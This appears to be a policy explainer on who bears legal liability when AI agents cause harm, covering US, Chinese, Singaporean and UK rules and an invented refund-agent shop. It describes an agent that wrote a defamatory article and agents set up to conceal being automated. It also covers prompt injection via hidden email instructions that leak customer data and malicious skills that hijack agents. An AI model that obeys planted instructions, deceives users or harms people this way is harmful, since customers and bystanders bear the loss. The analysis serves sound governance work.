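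The shop hasn't trained a model, so it has no duties under these laws wherever it operates. A retailer with $1 billion in revenue would have no duties either if it built its refund agent on a rented model. The laws do bind Anthropic because it develops Claude. But the information SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish concerns catastrophic risks, so the shop can't use it to find out how often a hidden instruction in an email could trigger a refund.

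### Carelessness, and the excuse that the AI did it

A person harmed by an agent in California can rely on the state's ordinary negligence rule. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The rule predates AI and has no exception for small businesses or hobbyists. The injured person must show that the builder or operator was careless and that this caused the harm. It might be careless, for example, to protect an agent's control panel with the password "a", or to give the agent a full-access Stripe key when it only needs to issue refunds.

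California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. It creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

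Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's order history to another. The shop's owner couldn't defend a lawsuit by pointing out that nobody told the agent to do this. If a malicious skill from ClawHub had taken over the agent, the owner could show this and ask the court to assign part of the fault to the skill's publisher. The customer might answer that the danger was foreseeable, since researchers had already found hundreds of such skills. A trace of the run and evidence that someone had checked the skill before installing it would help the owner.

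The words "developed, modified, or used" in AB 316 can cover the company that made the model, the freelancer who adapted the agent and the shop that ran it. The law stops all three from blaming the software and leaves the court to divide responsibility among them according to the evidence.

The operator of MJ Rathbun denied ordering or reading the article that attacked Scott Shambaugh. In a Californian defamation case, it would not be enough for the operator to argue that the agent acted on its own. But defamation law requires some fault, and the operator could argue that they had no reason to expect such an article. Shambaugh would also have to identify the operator. American courts can let someone sue an unnamed person and then demand account records from a company such as GitHub, but those records might not lead to a real person.

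For a builder abroad, the main question is whether an American court has jurisdiction, which generally requires that the builder directed some activity at the state concerned. A European shop that regularly ships lamps to California might meet that test, while a hobbyist whose agent happened to write about a Californian might not. An injured person who wins may also struggle to collect from a builder with no property in the United States.

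### Deception and broken promises

In the United States, federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The studio that used Claude to run dating characters, with instructions never to admit to being automated, would be an obvious target for the FTC if it had charged Americans for the conversations. A shop could also face enforcement if its refund agent routinely promised refunds that the shop didn't pay.

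In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold AI sales agents to small businesses. The case was mainly about the company's promises of earnings and refunds to its own customers, so it gives little guidance on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

A small Canadian case comes closer to the shop's situation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot could only answer questions, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. Still, a shop whose agent promised a refund by email would struggle to explain why it should be treated differently.

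### Who enters the website?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and allows some victims to sue. A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raised the question of who "accesses" a website when an agent does the clicking.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon using customers' own accounts. A district court temporarily barred the agent from the site. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central finding under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The court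 rejected Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law for the same reason, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

According to an extract of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. This resembles a self-hosted harness with a rented model, such as OpenClaw with Claude. If courts applied the same reasoning there, the operator, not Anthropic, would be accessing Amazon.

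The ruling therefore helps suppliers more than operators. Cooley reads it as giving AI developers some protection. But someone who builds an agent and runs it for themselves is both developer and user, so they can't argue that a separate user accessed the site. This will rarely matter when people send agents into their own accounts, because the website has given them permission to log in. An operator whose agent used stolen passwords would not have that permission.

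The decision also leaves much open. Ropes & Gray (2026) says no appeals court had decided the question before, and ties the answer to the facts of this case. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding the final outcome. They also observed that the agent depends on its user's directions. A court might find it harder to say that the user "accessed" a site if an agent like MJ Rathbun had worked unattended for 59 hours and chosen the site itself.

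Website operators have other ways to respond, such as closing an account or suing a customer who breaks the terms of service. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, call the decision an early guidepost for assessing legal options against outside agents.

Amazon, the FTC and the Canadian customer all brought cases over products or services that companies offered to the public. No well-known court ruling or enforcement action outside the EU concerns a self-built agent. Smaller disputes may exist, since many settle before trial or end in courts that publish few decisions.

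### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI act with duties for anyone who developed or used "high-risk" systems. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing it, SB 26-189. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as a lighter regime that drops several of the original obligations. The bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

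Colorado's new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law requires transparency and documentation and gives affected people certain rights. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although the firm noted in May that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, the maker of the Grok models, could delay it.

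A €38 refund is unlikely to count as a consequential decision, but hiring typically does. If the shop opened a branch in Denver and used its screening agent there, the agent's scores would probably influence who got an interview, even if a manager made the final choice. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that the law also places duties on developers, so a shop that built and used its own screening agent could have to meet both sets of duties. The EU's high-risk rules require much more for the same agent.

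### Federal standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, began a programme for agents in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the programme covers security, identity and *interoperability*, the ability of agents and services from different makers to work together.

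The first steps were consultations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited people from finance, health care and education to describe the problems they had had using agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another NIST centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what those agents are authorised to do. It outlines a proposed project and is not a finished standard that the shop could follow.

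NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring its advice, but its standards could matter in a negligence case because courts often look at recognised practice when they decide what ordinary care requires. If NIST recommended a separate, restricted credential for every agent, a builder whose agent used the owner's password would find it harder to argue that they had taken ordinary care.

### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

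In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some of these people said several organisations had told staff to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The ban extended to certain employees' personal phones if they used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

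Other authorities warned publicly. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that the industry ministry had published security guidelines through its vulnerability database, and that the central bank had separately warned about AI in the financial sector.

The notices to state bodies work like an employer's rules for its own staff and equipment, so a private shop in Shanghai could go on using OpenClaw. The Daily Perspective's *China rushes to contain OpenClaw* (2026), an article from a news site that has since closed, reported that some local authorities were subsidising private companies' use of the program at the time.

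This combination fits national policy. The government wants agents and smart devices to spread quickly, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) cites a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027. Pursuing that target doesn't require a bank to allow agents with broad permissions on its office computers.

### China's policy on agents in general

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for all kinds of agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines divide an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make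 alone. Under the guidelines, users should know what the agent decides by itself and have the final say.

The shop's refund rules already follow this pattern, since only small payments go out without the owner's approval. The Chinese document sets no such limits and does not specify which decisions belong in which group.

Supervision depends on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to allow, and can require makers to file information about an agent, have it tested or recall it. For everyday office work and entertainment, the document relies on self-assessment, reporting, industry rules and control by platforms. A small business with an ordinary office agent would therefore deal mostly with its platform. If the business hosted the agent itself, it's unclear who would check the self-assessment.

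In translation, the May document reads more like a work programme than a set of rules. It calls for research, new tools and future standards, and its security provisions contain no deadlines or fines. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* nevertheless describes it as rules that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Builders still have to follow China's existing laws, including binding measures from 2023 on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. These measures allow the authorities to have non-compliant foreign services blocked. They could apply to a refund agent that answers Chinese customers, but not to an agent that only sorts a company's own invoices.

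In June, China published a national guideline on connecting agents with each other. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it as a system of digital identity cards. By September, China had started drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that this standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

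The rules with the most visible effect on builders cover AI services that imitate human personalities, and weren't written for agents that use tools. They took effect on 15 July, the same day that two large Chinese AI services, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, were due to shut down the features that let users create personalised agents. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Doubao described the closure as a "product adjustment", and one industry observer thought that weak commercial prospects had contributed, so the new rules may not have been the only cause. Users who objected spoke of long companionship with their agents, which suggests that many of these were characters to talk to rather than agents that used tools.

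China's digital development plan for 2026 to 2030 promises specific rules for agents and standards for identifying them. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan doesn't yet explain how to verify an agent's identity or its authority to act for a user. The plan also raises the adoption target to more than 90% by 2030.

On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约* (2026), the pact calls for risk assessments, monitoring during use and a mechanism that cuts an agent off when it behaves abnormally. A builder who uses a signatory's platform may benefit from these controls, but the pact doesn't bind someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs the agent at home.

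### Singapore's division of responsibility

Singapore announced its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The digital ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations. The framework carries no penalties, but Singapore's ordinary laws, including those on personal data, still apply.

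The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes between model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, providers of finished systems, deployers and end users. If the shop built its own agent, it would be both system provider and deployer, much as it would be under the EU's AI Act.

The deployer remains accountable for what the agent does. In its framework, IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, advises deployers to set out in contracts each supplier's duties on security, performance and data protection. A small business that accepts a model provider's standard conditions can't negotiate such terms as a bank could. IMDA advises deployers in that position to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, look for another product, or give the agent less access. In practice, the small business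 carries most of the responsibility because it can change its own agent more easily than its suppliers' terms.

Responsibility is also divided within the organisation. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security staff set minimum protections and try to break them, and users report problems. In a company with 50 employees, one person may hold two of these roles, which makes it less likely that anyone will test the agent independently.

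IMDA also published a case study on OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab and Microsoft. The advice is quite specific:

- Don't use OpenClaw as supplied for systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.
- Keep it off computers that people use for their main work and that contain sensitive data.
- Build several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything.
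- Enforce human approval in the system, not through the prompt.
- Before relying on a restriction, tell the agent to do something forbidden and check that it fails.
- Don't leave the agent unsupervised for long periods.

A refund agent running on the owner's laptop with OpenClaw's default settings would go against most of this list. The shop could follow much of it by turning on the sandbox, moving the agent to a separate machine and enforcing the refund rules outside the model. The last item on the list would be harder to follow, because the shop built the agent partly to answer emails at night.

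The framework includes an example of choosing which work needs supervision. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, replaced its own system for IT support requests with an agent. Dayos rated each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

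Dayos is describing a product it sells and gives no error rates, but its three questions are useful for the shop. A wrong €38 refund does little damage, which favours automation, but it is hard to undo, so the shop still needs its daily cap.

### The United Kingdom

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* names the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, among the authorities that have commented on agents. UK data-protection law already applies to a business of any size whose agent handles customers' personal details. It can also apply to a business abroad that offers goods to people in the UK, but generally not to someone who uses an agent only for personal or household purposes.

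## Where along the chain should legal duties fall?

Most duties specific to AI fall on the developers of the largest models and, in the EU, on businesses that supply or use AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among everyone who contributes to an agent, from the model provider and framework vendor to the operator of a tool server. Legislators could put new duties on model developers, on builders and operators, or on intermediaries such as marketplaces and payment services. They could also let courts and insurers settle most questions of responsibility after something goes wrong.

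### Model developers

Model developers are few, they have money and expertise, and an improvement to one model benefits every agent that uses it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call them a sensible place to start regulating, but worry about people who change a model after its release. They use *downstream developer* for anyone who modifies another company's model, either by training it further or by adding *scaffolding*, which includes harnesses. The freelancer who built the shop's refund agent would therefore count, but someone who uses a model without modifying it would not.

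Such changes can improve a model substantially at low cost. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied improved a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The law could therefore require model developers to test what their models can do inside a harness, screen customers who want to modify them, and cut off those who make prohibited changes. But Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be "impractical for open models", and that no developer can predict every modification. Anthropic can see that the shop's agent has a refund tool, but not what else the Stripe key permits or whether the sandbox is on. Strict duties might also lead developers to store customers' conversations for long periods or to forbid useful modifications.

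Still, some failures originate in the model, whatever the builder did. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that American courts borrow a "malfunction" rule from product liability. If a model acted much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, an injured person could bring a claim against the developer before a jury without further proof of carelessness. The rule might apply to a model that obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction to send out a customer list. It would not make anyone responsible for the permissions that gave the model access to the list.

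### Builders and operators

Builders and operators choose those permissions and the agent's purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower a person's duty of care. If an employee emailed the customer list to a stranger, the shop would be responsible, and it should also be responsible if its AI agent did so.

But builders are numerous, and many know little about AI. According to Williams and colleagues, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 in 2023. Dean Ball asks in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk of errors they couldn't have foreseen, such as those caused by prompt injection. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that a stricter standard for specialised agents could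 lead companies like OpenAI and Google to leave building them to firms with fewer resources, whose agents would be less safe.

Williams and colleagues propose a narrow rule to limit how many downstream developers would have legal duties. It would cover only those who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think their change could create an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable. The paper recommends starting with duties on model developers and voluntary guidance, partly because there are few verified examples of harm from modified models.

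That rule wouldn't apply to the shop, however careless it was, because giving Claude a full-access Stripe key doesn't alter Claude's safeguards. Ordinary carelessness needs different duties, which could be ones a builder can meet without understanding the model, such as a restricted key, a spending cap and a stop control that works from a phone. Ball's objection has less force against these duties, because the owner can limit what any email can trigger even without foreseeing the wording of a malicious one.

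### The layer that coordinates agents

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) want oversight to shift towards *orchestration*, which sits between the model and the finished agent. In orchestration, one agent divides up a job, assigns the parts to other agents and checks their work. A larger shop might have a coordinating agent that passes each email to one agent for order lookups and another for refunds. A mistake by the coordinator can spread to every agent it directs.

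Hacker and Holweg consider a new legal category for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many businesses adapt for their own use. It would be cheaper for one supplier to assess such an agent than for every customer to do so. The harness, the software around the model, can add risks by giving the model tools, memory and autonomy, even when the model is too small to fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under what they call an "Article 25 for agents", whoever assembled a model into a base agent would take on duties similar to a model developer's.

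They then argue against the idea because most of the risk comes from the model, which the EU already regulates, and another layer of rules would burden small companies. They add that cybersecurity and liability law cover part of the remaining risk, and conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. For now, they would set minimum review intervals for agents in high-risk uses and give builders who become providers of high-risk systems a right to information from the model's developer.

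The claim that most of the risk comes from the model doesn't fit the shop's case well. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default whichever model the owner picks, so a duty on Anthropic wouldn't change that default. An "Article 25 for agents" might not change it either, because OpenClaw comes without a model, and the person who combines the two is arguably the shop owner who pastes in an API key. To change the default, legislators would have to put a duty on whoever publishes the harness, and many publishers give their software away.

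### Should people who publish free code have duties?

Open-source developers object to holding model creators liable for harmful uses. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that a model's creator can't prevent such uses any more than "the developer of a web browser, calculator, or word processor could". He says that if creators were liable, only big companies with legal teams could afford to make such tools. He would instead regulate risky applications, such as those in healthcare.

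The objection is at least as strong for a free harness. A volunteer who publishes one earns nothing from it and, like the OpenClaw Foundation, can't switch off other people's copies. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) rejects immunity for open-source developers but sets out three arguments for it: free code is a gift that people should accept as it is, legal costs could destroy a valuable shared resource, and publishing code is a form of free expression.

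Howard is right about later use. If a fraudster uses a harness to write to victims, the harness has worked properly, and its maintainer could prevent this only by monitoring every user or no longer publishing it. But maintainers may still be to blame for their own mistakes, just as the maker of a word processor may be to blame for a flaw that lets a document take over the reader's computer, though not for a blackmail letter written with it. Similarly, under American product law, the supplier of a sound, general-purpose component isn't normally liable for the finished product, but the supplier of a defective one can be.

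Giving a product away is also a weak argument against liability. Choi explains that under common law, people who donate contaminated food can still be liable, although legislatures have granted them some protection. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. *Tainted Source Code* proposes an exemption for code shared for research, to protect expression.

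The hardest objection to answer is that liability could lead to the loss of a shared resource. Choi hopes that liability would discourage careless amateurs and make committed maintainers more professional, but also cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects each had a single maintainer. One of these was XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Someone using a false identity contributed to it for about two years, gained the right to change the code and later added a backdoor. The maintainer was an unpaid volunteer, and the threat of a lawsuit might only have made them quit sooner.

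A narrower duty would avoid much of this damage. Pusey (2025), speaking at a conference on the encryption software OpenSSL, said maintainers might already face claims if they promise that their code is safe, or if they know of a critical flaw but keep promoting the code for sensitive uses. Volunteers can avoid both situations by being honest about their code. A funded organisation such as the OpenClaw Foundation could reasonably owe more, including safe default settings.

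### Intermediaries

Choi expects more from duties on the sites that host code than from lawsuits against volunteers. A site such as GitHub can verify identities and scan for vulnerabilities across all its projects, at a lower cost than if maintainers did so separately. The same reasoning applies to ClawHub. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes similar proposals for companies that rent out computing power, which could check who their customers are, keep records and enforce rules.

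*How to Count AIs* proposes extending duties to businesses that deal with agents. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to be registered, and businesses would have to check the agents' registration. A business that didn't check might share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents could lose access to the ordinary financial system.

Such checks collect information about honest people too. *Private Again* (2026) suggests that companies providing agents could keep audit trails and release them only when a judge authorises it. This would restrict who sees the records, but the companies would still have to collect them.

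A duty to screen agents also gives a platform an excuse to shut out competitors. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) compares agents authorised by a user to screen readers and ad blockers, which the law has long protected. It argues that courts should make platforms be more explicit about how they treat agents. According to *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025), giving the power to agent companies instead wouldn't necessarily help, because they also rank and route what users see. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every gatekeeper to publish its criteria and allow appeals.

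Some intermediaries are easier to avoid than others. *Beyond Training* cites the argument that capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete. Payment services are harder to avoid for anyone who wants customers' money. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, raises the question of who counts as the "customer" in an identity check when an agent controls the account. For the shop, the obvious answer is the business that opened the account.

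### Liability and insurance

Courts can deal with harms that no legislator predicted, and they impose costs only after harm has occurred. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) addresses cases in which the user didn't choose the harmful step and the developer didn't specifically foresee it. Courts would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. If the agent was only a tool, ordinary product law would apply. If it departed from the task on its own, courts would draw on the rules for employees who stray from their work and on strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

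*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes holding whoever runs the model liable regardless of fault. Under that rule, Anthropic would pay for a mistake by the shop's agent if the agent used Claude, but the shop would pay if it ran a downloaded model itself.

A court judgment is worth little if the defendant can't pay it. Suppose a careless setup gives a shop worth €50,000 a 1% chance each year of a leak that causes €500,000 of harm. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, but the owner can expect to lose only €500. Halving the risk would prevent €2,500 of expected harm but save the owner only €250, so the owner has no financial reason to spend €1,000 on it.

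*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains how compulsory insurance can correct this. If the shop had to insure the full €500,000 at a price that matched the risk, halving the risk would lower the premium by about €2,500, which would easily cover the €1,000. The insurance has to be compulsory because the owner gains little from insuring losses that would fall on others.

Insurers also need a way to estimate the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing premiums on an agent's observable behaviour, its setting and the customers exposed to it, which would be difficult if a shop keeps no traces of its agent's actions. Since no authority has a list of self-built agents, a platform or payment service might have to ask for proof of insurance.

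Liability can also give model developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, according to Ramakrishnan, who concludes that regulators or independent experts must be able to check the developers' work before any harm occurs.

### A careless shop owner and a fraudster

Two invented cases show the extent of each kind of duty. In the first, a shop owner runs OpenClaw with Claude, leaves the sandbox off and lets the agent write to any address. A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent find a file of 6,000 customers' details and send it to a stranger.

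In the second, a fraudster abroad runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer. The agent answers questions about lamps that don't exist. Over four weeks, 2,000 people pay €40 each, or €80,000 in total, through a payment account that the fraudster opened with a stolen identity.

| Who has the duty | Careless shop owner | Fraudster abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Helps if the model learns to resist hidden instructions | Hardly helps, since answering customers politely is an ordinary ability |
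| **Builder and operator** | Helps if the duties are simple and the owner knows about them | Adds little, since fraud is already a crime |
| **Publisher of the harness** | Helps if the sandbox is on by default | Doesn't help, since the fraudster can change the settings or the code |
| **Intermediaries** | Helps a little, for example if the mail service blocks unusual attachments | Helps most, through the payment service |
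| **Liability and insurance** | Can compensate customers if the shop has insurance | Works only if someone finds the fraudster and money to seize |

In the shop's case, a duty on the operator puts responsibility on the person who could have turned on the sandbox. A duty on the publisher would probably prevent more leaks, because it also protects owners who have never heard of a sandbox.

Suing the developer of the fraudster's model would be difficult. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a user's malicious instructions can break the legal link between a developer and the harm, although a developer who carelessly made a tool easy to exploit may still share liability. It would also be hard to argue that the ability to discuss delivery times makes a model defective.

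The payment service could hold a new seller's money for 14 days. If buyers paid at a steady rate and their complaints led the service to freeze the account on day 14, it could return the €40,000 collected so far, and the other 1,000 buyers would never pay. The service wouldn't need to read any messages or know that an agent wrote them. But honest new sellers would wait two weeks for their money, and the hold wouldn't protect buyers whom the fraudster persuaded to pay in cryptocurrency.
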